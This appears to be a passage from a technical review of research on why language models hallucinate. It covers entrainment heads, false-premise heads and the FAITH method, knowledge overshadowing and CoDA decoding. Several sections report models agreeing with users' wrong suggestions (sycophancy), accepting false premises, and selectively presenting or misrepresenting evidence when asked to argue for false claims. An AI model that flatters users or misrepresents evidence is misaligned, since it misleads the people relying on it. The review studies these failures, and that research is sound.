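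The base version of Llama 3.1 8B answered 79.4% of LRE questions correctly when they were asked on their own, but only 44.7% after a true sentence about something else. Its accuracy fell to 22.4% after a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France". The chat version's accuracy fell less, from 79.2% to 73.0% after the true sentences and 55.3% after the false ones. The false statements don't test distraction alone, because a model that answers "France" may be accepting the false claim about Tokyo.

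Liu and Chu also searched for entrainment heads in three base models and their chat versions. They counted a head as shared if the search switched it off for at least 8 of 16 relations, and between 2% and 4% of all heads were shared. The table shows averages over the six models. The distracting sentence is true but about something else.

| Heads off | Sentence-level entrainment | Accuracy on the question alone | Accuracy with distracting sentence |
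|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
| Relation-specific | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Random, as many as shared | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |

Switching off the relation-specific heads almost eliminated entrainment but raised accuracy with the distracting sentence by only 1.4 points. Accuracy on the question alone fell from 77.5% to 70.7%, which suggests that switching off the heads also damaged the model's ability to answer. This may be why the gain was so small. Another possibility is that many of the wrong answers have a cause other than the tendency to repeat the sentence. These figures aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

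### When the wrong answer is not in the prompt

Entrainment could explain why a model might answer "London" when asked where Jack London was born, because "London" is in the question. It does not explain the answer "England", which would require the model to combine the name with the fact that the city of London is in England.

A word in the prompt can pull the answer towards itself even when it is irrelevant. In *Do LLMs dream of elephants (when told not to)?*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) showed that GPT-2 puts the Eiffel Tower in Chicago if the prompt first states that it is *not* in Chicago. The older Llama 7B made the same mistake when the statement was repeated several times. Copying could explain these answers, but Jiang and colleagues also found that a related word could be enough. For example, "France" in the prompt could pull the answer towards "French".

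Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied such answers systematically in *Stochastic Chameleons*. Llama 3 8B normally completes "The original language of *A Secret* was" with "French", but it answered "Japanese" when the prompt began with "Honda Civic, produced by Honda". They propose that the question sets the class of the answer, here a language, and that the model then chooses a member of that class associated with something in the prompt, here "Japanese" because Honda is from Japan. Similarly, "England" would fit the class "country" and the word "London". This could also explain why a model from the same family wrote about residents of Bishkek when a user's profile mentioned only Kyrgyzstan.

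One experiment paired about 27,600 questions covering 39 relations with 3,900 irrelevant sentences. Adding a sentence changed the top answer 38.3% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 48.0% of the time in Mistral 7B. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% in Llama 3, partly because the model often replaced one wrong answer with another. Accuracy can therefore understate how often irrelevant text changes a model's answer.

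To test their explanation, the researchers examined 500 likely answers that the irrelevant sentence had introduced. An answer qualified if it was among the model's top three with the sentence but not among its top ten without it. Of the 500, 84.4% belonged to the right class, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the sentence, and 71.0% did both. Because the researchers selected only answers that the sentence had introduced, these results do not show that 71% of all hallucinations arise this way.

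The logit lens shows the two stages in one example. At the final position, Llama 3's top prediction was "languages" through much of the middle of the network, then "English", and "Japanese" only in the last layer. Activation patching suggested that information from the question starts to reach the final position around layer 8, while information from the irrelevant sentence arrives from layer 17. Both then compete to determine the answer.

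Cheng and colleagues tested this by making the model attend only to the question in layers 17 and 24, on 1,000 prompts where the irrelevant sentence had determined the answer. The average probability of the answer based on that sentence fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and the model switched to an answer based on the question in 465 cases. Doing the same in two random layers reduced the probability by only 4.5 percentage points.

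This is some of the most direct evidence that misdirected attention can cause a wrong answer. Blocking attention to the irrelevant sentence in two layers changed the answer in almost half of these cases. But the new answer was not necessarily correct, and the experiment identified layers rather than individual heads.

### Do larger models resist distraction better?

*Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured entrainment in two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. The table shows how much each kind of context raised the distractor's logit in the smallest and largest Cerebras-GPT models, with example contexts for the prompt "The capital of Germany is". The false statements are about the subject of the question itself, unlike those used by Niu and colleagues.

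| Context | 111 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False: The capital of Germany is Munich. | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| Related: The capital of France is Paris. | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| Irrelevant: Dolphins are mammals. | 3.02 | 4.61 |
| Random: Telescope. | 0.82 | 1.97 |

Kukreja and colleagues fitted a power law to each row, $E(N) = aN^b$, where $E$ is the rise in the logit and $N$ is the number of parameters. The exponent $b$ was −0.33 for false statements and 0.22 for random words. Doubling a model's size therefore reduces the effect of a false statement by about 20% and increases that of a random word by about 16%. The effects changed with size in the same directions in Pythia.

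They conclude that larger models are better at ignoring false claims but worse at ignoring irrelevant tokens. The second finding doesn't mean that a larger model is more likely to give a random word as its answer. A random word in the prompt got a bigger boost in the largest Cerebras-GPT model than in the smallest, but the correct answer was also much stronger to begin with. Even after the boost, the correct answer's lead over the random word was 8.24 in the largest model, compared with 5.54 in the smallest.

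In newer models, scale alone does not seem to solve the problem, at least up to 70 billion parameters. Liu and Chu found that sentence-level entrainment generally falls slightly as models grow. In the Qwen3 family, it fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion when the context was a statement of opinion. When the context was a false factual statement, it rose slightly with size, unlike the result for single answers in Cerebras-GPT. Cheng and colleagues found that an irrelevant sentence supplied the top answer in about 24% of cases for Llama 3 70B and 25% for the 8B model.

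### Why the tendency is also useful

A language model has to use the words in its prompt to be useful. If a user pastes in a contract and asks for the tenant's name, the answer is a word from the prompt. A word that has already appeared in a text is also often a good guess for the next word, and Olsson and colleagues note that models generally predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones.

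Copying also lets a model learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) removed the 1% or 3% of heads that most strongly matched repeated patterns and concluded that this kind of learning depends on them.

Even a distracting sentence can make the correct answer more likely. Llama 3.1 8B tends to complete "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words such as "love" and "football". When "In Russia, the primary language is Russian" comes first, the model favours "Spanish", because the added sentence shows that the answer should be the name of a language. On questions about countries' languages, related sentences like this raised the average probability of the correct answer from 23% to 56%. Sentences about unrelated facts raised it by the same amount, so any ordinary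 factual statement may be enough to suggest that the next sentence is factual too. A random word lowered the probability to 18%.

Removing entrainment without also weakening a model's use of its prompt is therefore hard. When Zheng and Shi switched off their 80 shared heads, the model could still correct spelling and translate words from examples. But on a harder test that required learning made-up pairings from the prompt, the right answer was among the model's top ten for 61.0% of questions, down from 66.9%.

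## Why do models go along with a false detail in a question?

A user might ask why Albert Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics, when his prize was for 1921. A model may reply that he won it in 1920 for explaining the photoelectric effect, even if it gives the right year when asked directly. Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) call the false assumption in such a question a false premise. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, they traced these errors to a few attention heads in Llama 2.

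This is the clearest early case of an error traced to particular attention heads in a model that has learned the fact. Missing knowledge is a poor explanation for this error, though it could explain many of those in earlier sections.

### Questions about facts the model could recall

Yuan and colleagues took facts about prizes and film release dates from Wikidata and asked the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and 13B about each one. They kept a fact only if the model's reply contained the right answer. They then replaced the true detail with a false one and put each altered fact into four question templates. For films, this gave 1,001 facts and 4,004 questions for each model.

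Llama 2 13B scored 100% on the direct questions, as the selection guarantees, but only 24.3% on the film questions with a false year. The table shows how much the wording mattered and gives the accuracy with FAITH, the researchers' method for limiting the attention heads they blamed.

| Question about a film | 7B | 7B with FAITH | 13B | 13B with FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why it was released in [false year] | 79% | 94% | 52% | 82% |
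| What the film released in [false year] describes | 41% | 81% | 42% | 81% |
| What the [false year] film is about | 42% | 65% | 2% | 50% |
| Who the main characters in the [false year] film are | 24% | 71% | 1% | 24% |
| **Average** | **47%** | **78%** | **24%** | **59%** |

An answer counted as correct only if it contained the true year, so a model that listed a film's characters without mentioning any year got no credit, even though it had arguably answered the question. The 13B model's score is lowest on the two questions that give it the least reason to discuss the date, so 24.3% probably overstates how often it accepted the false year. Still, some answers clearly did accept it, including one that explained at length why *Dazed and Confused* came out in 1992, when the film is from 1993.

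### Testing one head at a time

To see whether a head interferes with a fact, the researchers needed a prompt where the fact itself is the next thing to write. They added a fill-in-the-blank sentence after each question, which asked the model to complete the true fact according to its own knowledge. They then ran the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the original question, and the researchers store the output of every head.
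2. In the masked run, a placeholder such as "XX" replaces the false detail, and they store the outputs again.
3. In the last run, the model reads the original question again. One head gets its output from the masked run, while all the others keep their outputs from the clean run.

The influence of head $h$ is the change in the score of the true answer $o$:

$$E_h = P'_h(o) - P(o)$$

Here $P(o)$ is the score in the clean run and $P'_h(o)$ is the score in the last run. If $E_h$ is large and positive, the true answer scores higher when the head acts as it would without the false detail. A head whose $E_h$ often exceeds a set threshold across many questions is a "false premise head".

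In Llama 2 7B, the most influential heads were mainly in the first half of the network (layers 0 to 15 of 32). Yuan and colleagues illustrate two of them, in the second and sixth layers, with a question about why *12 Angry Men* was released in 1956, although it came out in 1957. Both heads attend mostly to tokens close to the current one. The researchers conclude that false premise heads cause errors by failing to capture the connection between the false detail and the subject.

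### Switching the heads off

FAITH sets the output of these heads to zero, but only at the tokens of the false detail. It does this to 5 of the 1,024 heads in the 7B model and 15 or 20 of the 1,600 in the 13B model.

They summarise the result as a gain of nearly 20% from constraining about 1% of heads. That matches the smallest of their four average gains, which was on prize questions in the 13B model. Accuracy there rose from 4.8% to 24.3%, while the 7B model's accuracy on pra prize questions rose from 14.4% to 38.6%. Accuracy on film questions rose more, by 31 points in the 7B model and 35 in the 13B model. Switching off random heads instead left accuracy on film questions almost unchanged in both models.

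This is good evidence that the chosen heads contribute to the errors. But FAITH requires the false tokens to be identified beforehand, which the researchers could do because they had planted the false detail themselves. A chatbot with that information could correct the user without FAITH.

FAITH also corrects only the detail it targets. When asked about the main characters in the "1975" film *Family Plot*, Llama 2 originally accepted the year and gave a cast that included Katharine Ross and Julie Harris, who aren't in the film. With the heads switched off, it pointed out that the film is from 1976 but gave the same cast.

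### Do the heads overlook the subject or read the date?

The attention patterns only weakly support the proposed explanation. Early heads mostly attend to nearby tokens, so this pattern doesn't distinguish false premise heads from other early heads. Measures based on attention patterns can also miss an important head. In work on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user, *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) reports that none of six such measures flagged the head most specific to this behaviour, which was revealed only by ablation.

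Word order raises a bigger problem. In "the 1975 film *Family Plot*", the year comes before the title, so no attention head at the year could connect the two. Yet FAITH raised the 7B model's accuracy on the two templates with this order from 42% to 65% and from 24% to 71%.

Another possibility is that these heads help the model read the year. Llama 2 splits "1956" into four separate digits, and early heads that attend to nearby tokens could help combine them, as other heads do with the parts of a name. Switching such heads off might garble the false year, so that the model relies on what it learned in training instead. This would explain why FAITH works even if no head has a special role in false premises. If so, FAITH should also make it harder for the model to use a correct year, which Yuan and colleagues did not test.

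The three-run test also may not measure the route by which heads cause the error. Only attention heads move information between positions, so if the last run freezes all the other heads at every position, nothing the tested head writes at the false year can reach the blank. The test would then detect only what the head adds at the blank itself, whereas FAITH switches the head off at the false year. The test evidently still selects useful heads, since random ones didn't help.

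The blank also doesn't show directly what the model would do with the user's question, because filling it in requires the true fact, while the question is about something else. The researchers assume that a model that fails one is likely to fail the other. The improvement in full answers under FAITH supports this, but only for the heads they tried.

Some of the errors may also come from the entrainment heads described in the last section, since the false year is a word in the prompt. Researchers found the two sets of heads in different models, so we can't compare them head by head.

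### Do the heads work on other questions, and what does it cost?

In Llama 2 7B, false premise heads found on prize questions raised accuracy on film questions to about 77%, roughly matching heads found on film questions. Transfer was much less even in the 13B model, where three of the four sets of prize heads raised accuracy on film questions to between 38% and 43%, and the fourth raised it to 63%. With the three weaker sets, accuracy was still 12% or less on the two templates that put the year before the title.

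The false detail in the prize examples is also a year, such as 1919 instead of 1918 for Max Planck. The transfer therefore shows that the heads matter for more than one topic, but it doesn't show that they matter when the false detail is a place, person or cause.

Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, tested FAITH on a wider range of questions and newer models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. On questions about cancer and questions from a search engine, FAITH changed the share of answers that accepted or ignored the false premise by at most 3 percentage points in any model.

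FAITH cut Llama 3 8B's rate of outright failure from 33% to 24% on synthetic questions, such as one asking when Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe. But the model also answered fewer sound questions normally (42%, down from 55%) and wrongly rejected more of them. In this case at least, switching off the heads seems to have made the model more likely to reject premises in general.

These results show that FAITH isn't a ready-made fix, but they are a poor test of whether newer models have false premise heads. Wang and colleagues describe disabling the heads reported for the film questions, and those heads were found in Llama 2. Head 22 in one layer of Llama 2 has no particular relation to head 22 in the same layer of Qwen, so unless the heads were located again in each model, the test may have disabled more or less arbitrary ones. The questions also weren't limited to facts the models knew, and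 FAITH can't restore a fact that a model never learned.

### How newer models handle false premises

Newer models still accept many false premises. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested several models in December 2025 on questions and requests built from about 13,000 claims. Reasoning, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, raised the share of false claims challenged from 69% to 74% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 63% to 68% for GPT-5 Mini. The reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims.

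The prompts ranged from a neutral question about a false claim to a demand for an article supporting it. With the strongest wording, reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims. Those failures may come as much from following instructions as from misreading a detail. In 43% of the 240 failures the researchers read, the model presented evidence selectively or misrepresented it.

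Prompts can make models challenge more false premises, but the models then challenge sound ones too. Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Flash on cancer questions with an ordinary prompt and with automatically optimised prompts.

| Prompt | Accepts or ignores a false premise | Answers a sound question normally |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69% | 100% |
| Optimised for false premises only | 1% | 21% |
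| Optimised for both kinds of question | 49% | 96% |

The same model graded the answers, though its grades agreed well with human grades on three other sets of questions. The researchers also labelled 100 real chatbot questions by hand and found a false premise in only about 13% of them. If that rate is typical, a prompt that makes a model doubt most valid questions does more harm than good.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, found the same trade-off with questions from Reddit. When told to check premises, a model contested false and sound ones alike, including 57% of the sound ones. In five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the probability a model gave its answer barely distinguished false premises from sound ones (AUROC 0.50 to 0.58). A simple classifier that read the model's internal state did better (0.69 to 0.73). The models therefore seem to have some information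 about which premises are false, but not to use it well.

Newer models also differ in whether they correct false premises. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) found that, on some questions about images, GPT-5.4 went along with a false premise that Qwen3.6-Plus corrected.

### Later evidence that the model still has the right answer

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, looked for the true fact inside Minerva-7B, an Italian and English model, when it answered incorrectly. They presented the model with falsehoods about 25 facts in five ways. When the falsehood was an aside in a question about something else, such as the population of "London, capital of France", the model accepted it for 18 of the 25 facts. When the prompt stated the falsehood openly and asked for the truth, the model got only one to four facts wrong.

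In 25 of the 29 errors, a method similar to the logit lens showed the true answer among the ten highest-scoring tokens in at least one of the later layers. The researchers then removed the direction for the false token from the residual stream in layers 19 to 29. This corrected 11 of those 25 answers and made 3 worse, while removing a random direction corrected none.

The result supports the idea that a false detail can suppress a fact the model has learned. It doesn't show which heads are responsible. The intervention that worked was also in later layers than most of the false premise heads in Llama 2. The two findings are compatible if early heads help represent the false detail and later layers turn it into an answer.

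*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest parallel at the level of attention heads. The study used multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly until the user suggested a wrong answer. Patching showed that the user's opinion starts to affect the final position at around layer 12, while the model retrieves its answer from layer 17 onwards.

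Some attention heads might matter only because they help select any answer. To identify these, the researchers changed the correct letter by swapping the letters of two options, without stating an opinion. Late heads mattered with or without an opinion, but a small group of earlier heads mattered only when the user gave one. Ablating these "opinion heads" removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on ordinary questions. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same when the questions had no lettered options.

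This is stronger evidence than the original work on false premise heads, because it includes a control for answer selection and measures the loss in performance on ordinary questions. But in Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, the opinion signal was spread over more heads. Other work also links sycophancy to particular heads. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) found a small group in the middle layers that attend more to the user's disagreement, and *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that sycophancy and lying share heads in three models.

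An opinion also differs from a false detail mentioned in passing, and Minerva handled open falsehoods much better than hidden ones. The heads involved may differ as well. Chen and colleagues found that a different set of heads suppressed the correct answer when the user asked only "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer.

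## Why do common associations crowd out rarer ones?

Models can go along with a false premise in a prompt, but they can also ignore a detail in the prompt and give a more common answer. When researchers asked a GPT-3.5 model for outstanding female AI scientists, it named Yoshua Bengio and added that he was not female, so it evidently had the fact that should have ruled him out.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this knowledge overshadowing. A condition $A$ overshadows a condition $B$ when the model's answer $y$ is about as likely with both conditions in the prompt as with $A$ alone:

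$$p(y \mid A, B) \approx p(y \mid A)$$

Here $A$ is "AI scientist" and $B$ is "female". If most texts about AI scientists are about men, a model trained only on true statements can still produce a man's name too readily.

### Unequal numbers of examples

Zhang and colleagues first tested OLMo 7B, a 2024 model whose training text is public, so they could count how often each combination occurs. That text mentions female nurses 112,177 times and male nurses 5,124 times, and the model's list of outstanding male nurses included a woman. But the list also included a male soccer player, so the model sometimes missed the "nurse" condition instead of the "male" one. For AI scientists, the count was 431 men to no women, so the model may have learned little about female AI scientists that the more common association could crowd out. The researchers show only five such prompts.

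Their controlled experiments are more informative. They trained five existing models further on artificial facts, varying how many facts shared the same answer. In a location task, for example, five unrelated events might take place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul, a ratio of 5:1. Answering "Dubai" for the sixth event counts as a hallucination. The relative hallucination rate is the frequency of this error divided by how often the model correctly answers "Dubai" for the other five. The table shows the rates for locations.

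| Model | 10:1 | 25:1 | 50:1 | 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.2% | 59.4% | 67.8% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 53.6% | 56.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-J 6B | 28.8% | 40.2% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Phi-2 2.8B | 32.6% | 51.8% | 55.5% | 67.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 30.4% | 33.6% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

The rate also rose with imbalance for questions about time, gender and negation, except in Pythia 410M, where it fluctuated for gender and negation. This is good evidence that imbalance alone can cause the error, because the researchers controlled the data.

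The task is a crude version of the problem. The "Dubai" events share only the question and the answer, so the easiest pattern to learn is to answer "Dubai" whenever a question asks where something happened. That is more like guessing a nationality from how a name sounds than like answering the question about female AI scientists, where the model has to combine two familiar conditions.

The researchers also trained models on sequences of random tokens, which let them vary length precisely. The longer the shared text was relative to the part that distinguished the rare fact, the more often the models gave the common answer.

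### Why would a model overgeneralise?

Zhang and colleagues attribute overshadowing to generalisation, the ability to apply a learned pattern to new cases. They measured how far different training examples pushed the model's weights in the same direction, a sign that the model is learning a shared pattern. The hallucination rate rose and fell with this measure. It also rose when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small and usually improves generalisation.

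They add a theoretical argument based on a bound for the common facts:

$$\text{expected loss} \lesssim \text{training loss} + 2\mu\,\mathfrak{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of common examples, $\mathfrak{R}$ measures how easily the model could fit random noise, and $\delta$ is the probability that the bound fails. The factor $\mu$ shrinks as the shared text gets longer. More examples and longer shared text therefore both tighten the bound, in line with the experiments. But the bound covers only the common facts, so although it gives a reason to expect the model to learn "Dubai" well, it doesn't explain why the model would also answer "Dubai" for the exception.

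### The log-linear law

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, turned these observations into a formula for the relative hallucination rate, $R$. It has three variables:

- $P$ is relative popularity, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones.
- $L$ is relative length, the number of tokens in the whole prompt divided by the number in the distinguishing part.
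- $S$ is the number of parameters in the model.

Given the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", a model answered "Kim Jong Un", who is a politician. The distinguishing word, "singer", is one token and the rest of the prompt is six, so $L = (6+1)/1 = 7$.

The law gives a separate equation for each variable, with the other two held fixed:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}, \qquad R(L) = \beta \log\frac{L}{L_c}, \qquad R(S) = \gamma \log\frac{S}{S_c}$$

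The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how steeply the rate rises, and $P_c$, $L_c$ and $S_c$ are the values at which the predicted rate is zero. Multiplying a variable by ten adds the same number of percentage points to the predicted rate, whatever the variable's starting value.

The location results for Llama 2 7B show how this works. Between 10:1 and 100:1, the rate rose by 23.2 points, so with base-10 logarithms $\alpha$ is 23.2 and the equation becomes

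$$R(P) \approx 51.2 + 23.2\,\log_{10}\frac{P}{10}$$

This predicts 60.4% at 25:1 and 67.4% at 50:1, very close to the measured rates of 59.4% and 67.8%. The fit is worse for GPT-J, where a line through the end points predicts 47.6% and 61.8%, but the measured rates were 40.2% and 52.4%.

The line for Llama 2 also can't hold at every ratio. It passes 100% at around 1,270:1, and it gives 28% at 1:1, where the two answers are equally common.

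To test the law, the researchers fitted it to models trained from scratch on random tokens and used it to predict the rates for models fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the actual rate on average, or about 4 percentage points if the actual rate was 50%. That is impressive for such different data, although both kinds had the same artificial structure, in which many facts shared one answer and a few were exceptions.

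The evidence on model size is weaker. In the 2024 experiments on random tokens, the average rate rose only slightly with size across Pythia models, from 77.3% at 160 million parameters to 78.4% at 1.4 billion and 82.1% at 2.8 billion. Larger models from other families had higher rates, but those models also differ from Pythia in other ways.

Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the law properly on commercial models because they didn't have the training data, so they varied the length of a prompt instead. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave a dead cat in Schrödinger's box a 0% chance of being alive. When the prompt included a longer description of the box around the word "dead", it answered 50%, the usual answer to the puzzle. The longer prompt also resembled the puzzle more closely, so length may not explain the change in the answer.

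### How training first hides a rare fact and then recovers it

A model has limited capacity to store facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) argues that general patterns and isolated facts compete for the same information budget, and that training often prioritizes the patterns. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a method called PhantomCircuit to track a similar competition over the course of training.

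Researchers trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on random tokens. Each prompt had four background tokens and one distinguishing token. For every rare fact, there were 5, 25 or 100 common facts with the same background and a different answer. The relative rate of overshadowing often approached 100% early in training, then eventually fell to zero.

The researchers attribute this to the rare facts' small share of the total loss early in training. If every fact starts with the same loss, a rare fact accounts for a sixth of its group's loss when common facts outnumber it 5 to 1, and about 1% when they outnumber it 100 to 1. Training therefore improves the common answers first. Once the model has learned them, most of the remaining loss comes from the rare facts, and further training mainly corrects those. In the experiments, overshadowing began to decline as the rare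 facts' share of the loss neared its peak.

Larger models began to overshadow rare facts earlier but also recovered faster. Models trained on more unbalanced data did the same, partly because a more unbalanced dataset of the same size contains fewer rare facts to learn. Larger datasets slowed recovery.

These results complicate the log-linear law. Zhang and colleagues trained their models for 40 passes through the data and still found a rate of 92.7% for Pythia 2.8B at 100:1, while Huang and colleagues saw the effect disappear. The law may describe models at a certain stage of training rather than a permanent limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that commercial-scale models remain at that stage for many rare facts because their training data are so vast and varied. That is plausible, but the synthetic datasets Huang and colleagues used had at most 26 million tokens.

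### What the attention heads do meanwhile

PhantomCircuit also looks for a circuit, the small part of a network that matters most for a task. The researchers ran each model on a rare prompt and a matching common one. They scored every connection by how much its activity differed between the two prompts and how strongly that difference affected the rare answer's lead, then removed the connections with low scores.

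Since the distinguishing token is one of five, a head that spread its attention evenly would give it a weight of 0.2. Huang and colleagues call a head "high attention" if it gives the token more than that. High-attention heads appeared in the circuit when overshadowing declined, and some disappeared when it got worse. The circuit's average attention to the distinguishing token was also higher when overshadowing was weaker.

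Researchers traced the change in one model to a head in layer 5, which attends strongly to the distinguishing token and passes information to the MLP layer that follows. The logit lens showed the rare answer overtaking the common one at that layer. The head seemed to raise the rare answer's score and slow the growth of the common answer's.

This is the most direct evidence that overshadowing involves attention, but it doesn't show that weak attention causes it. The method selects connections that respond to the token distinguishing the two prompts, so it finds few in a model that treats both prompts alike. The appearance of the heads may therefore be another sign that the model has learned the rare fact.

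Token order is another problem. In the study's natural-language examples, the distinguishing words come last, as in "Analysis of the Starfire Crystal Engine reveals primary energy output cold ignition". The position where the answer begins already contains the last of those words, so the model can use it without an attention head moving it from an earlier position. But in "female AI scientists", a head has to carry "female" forward.

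### Recovering the rare answer

Huang and colleagues also tried to restore rare answers by removing connections. They trained Pythia 410M further on invented facts and chose prompts on which it still gave the common answer. For each prompt, they searched for the number of connections to remove that would give the rare answer the largest lead over the common one. In one case, the common answer's probability fell from 92% to 2%, while the rare answer's rose from 7% to 51%.

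The model evidently contained the rare association to some extent. But the paper reports only four such cases in detail, and the search favoured the desired answer on each prompt. The paper doesn't report whether the same search could promote an arbitrary wrong answer. Testing this would show how much the result depends on the search.

CoDA, the decoding method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes how the model chooses its next token and needs no further training. (The name stands for Contrastive Decoding to Amplify Overshadowed Knowledge.) It works in two steps:

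1. It masks one token of the prompt at a time and looks for a word whose removal makes the leading answers more likely, which suggests that those answers ignore the word. It also checks whether any likely answers appear only when the word is present.
2. It then favours answers that the word makes more likely, by subtracting the score without the word from the score with it.

For the original prompt $X$ and the prompt $X'$ with the word masked, the new score for most candidate tokens is

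$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

When asked for a famous African researcher in machine learning, a chatbot from the Qwen family answered Yoshua Bengio, who is Canadian. The table uses invented probabilities to show how CoDA could correct this error.

| Answer | With "African" | Without "African" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 30% | 40% | 0.75 |
| A researcher from Africa | 10% | 1% | 10 |

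The model would normally output Bengio, but CoDA selects the other answer because that answer has a higher ratio. CoDA selects only from tokens that are at least 1% as likely as the most likely token, since otherwise it could select a very unlikely word on its ratio alone.

The researchers tested CoDA on three datasets. MemoTrap includes requests to finish a proverb with an unusual word. NQ-Swap contains questions about a passage in which one name has replaced another, and the model should answer from the passage. Overshadow is the researchers' own dataset. The table shows the share of exactly correct answers.

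| Test | Llama 2 7B | With CoDA | Mistral 7B | With CoDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs (MemoTrap) | 28.8% | 41.9% | 31.3% | 42.5% |
| Swapped names (NQ-Swap) | 8.5% | 26.8% | 12.6% | 27.7% |
| Times of events (Overshadow) | 41.4% | 65.0% | 39.5% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens (Overshadow) | 20.8% | 46.8% | 21.6% | 49.5% |

CoDA beat the other methods in the comparison, including asking the model to reason step by step. On five general benchmarks, it changed the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by between −1.8 and +2.2 points. Even with CoDA, the models got most of the swapped-name questions wrong, and CoDA's first step predicted hallucinations with only 18% to 53% accuracy.

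The gains suggest that the ignored word often affects the probabilities, but not enough to change the top answer. CoDA uses only the model's output, so it can't show whether attention heads carried too little information from the word or later layers outweighed that information.

### Elon Ganor and the two pathways

In *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025) describe a similar competition between a common association and the context. Their method combines activation patching with other tools to draw a network of concepts for each layer, with a strength for every link. They interpret these networks as a competition between an associative pathway, which follows links between things that often occur together in training data, and a contextual pathway, which combines the words of the prompt.

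In the main example, the correct answer is Elon Ganor, who is much less famous than Elon Musk. The words "Elon" and "tech" activate "Musk" so strongly that the associative pathway overrides the contextual pathway, which would have to process the full name.

As with London Breed, any merged representation of the full name would be at the surname, so a subject head that reads from "Elon" would get only a first name strongly associated with Musk. But Bhatia and colleagues do not trace the error to particular heads. They also do not show that the model knew enough about Ganor to answer correctly, so missing knowledge could be another explanation for the answer "Musk".

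They divide the development of an error into three points:

- At the prediction onset, a wrong association begins to compete with the right one.
- At the semantic inversion point, the wrong association becomes stronger.
- At the commitment layer, the right association has collapsed and the wrong one is stable.

In an example from Qwen 3, a 2025 model, "money" starts to compete with the correct meaning, "river", at layer 15. The error is fixed by layer 28.

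Bhatia and colleagues call the commitment layer a point of no return, but to establish that, they would have to try to reverse errors before and after it. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, came closer to this test by sampling the same prompt repeatedly and copying internal states between runs with correct and hallucinated answers. Copying a state from a hallucinated run made a correct answer wrong in up to 87.5% of trials, while copying one from a correct run corrected a hallucinated answer in only up to 33.3%. A random patch had an effect in 12.5%. Errors therefore seem easier to cause than to undo, though some can still be reversed late in a 28-layer network.

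### Is the −0.863 correlation independent evidence?

Bhatia and colleagues summarise the contest in a number called Distributional Semantics Strength:

$$\text{DSS} = \frac{\text{total strength of the correct contextual pathways}}{\text{total strength of all active pathways}}$$

If the correct pathway has a strength of 0.2 and the wrong one 0.6, DSS is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. A model's average DSS had a correlation of −0.863 with its hallucination rate. In a linear fit, average DSS accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in hallucination rate between models.

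This is much weaker evidence than it seems. Calculating DSS requires knowing which pathways are correct, and therefore which answer is right. The main score also comes from the network at the final layer, where pathway strength directly shapes the answer probabilities. A low DSS means that the model's final state favours a wrong answer, so we would expect low scores to correlate strongly with wrong answers even if the two-pathway account were mistaken.

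A more independent test would calculate the score at an early layer, without labels for the right answer, and use it to predict errors on new prompts. An even better test would intervene on one pathway. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not causally isolated the pathways, and they call their account a testable hypothesis.

### Separating attention from stored associations

Zhang and colleagues changed the training data and measured the answers, which showed that imbalance can cause overshadowing. They did not measure attention, so, as with GPT-4's answer about Champaign, the attention heads may have carried enough information from "female", and the association between AI and Bengio may still have determined the answer.

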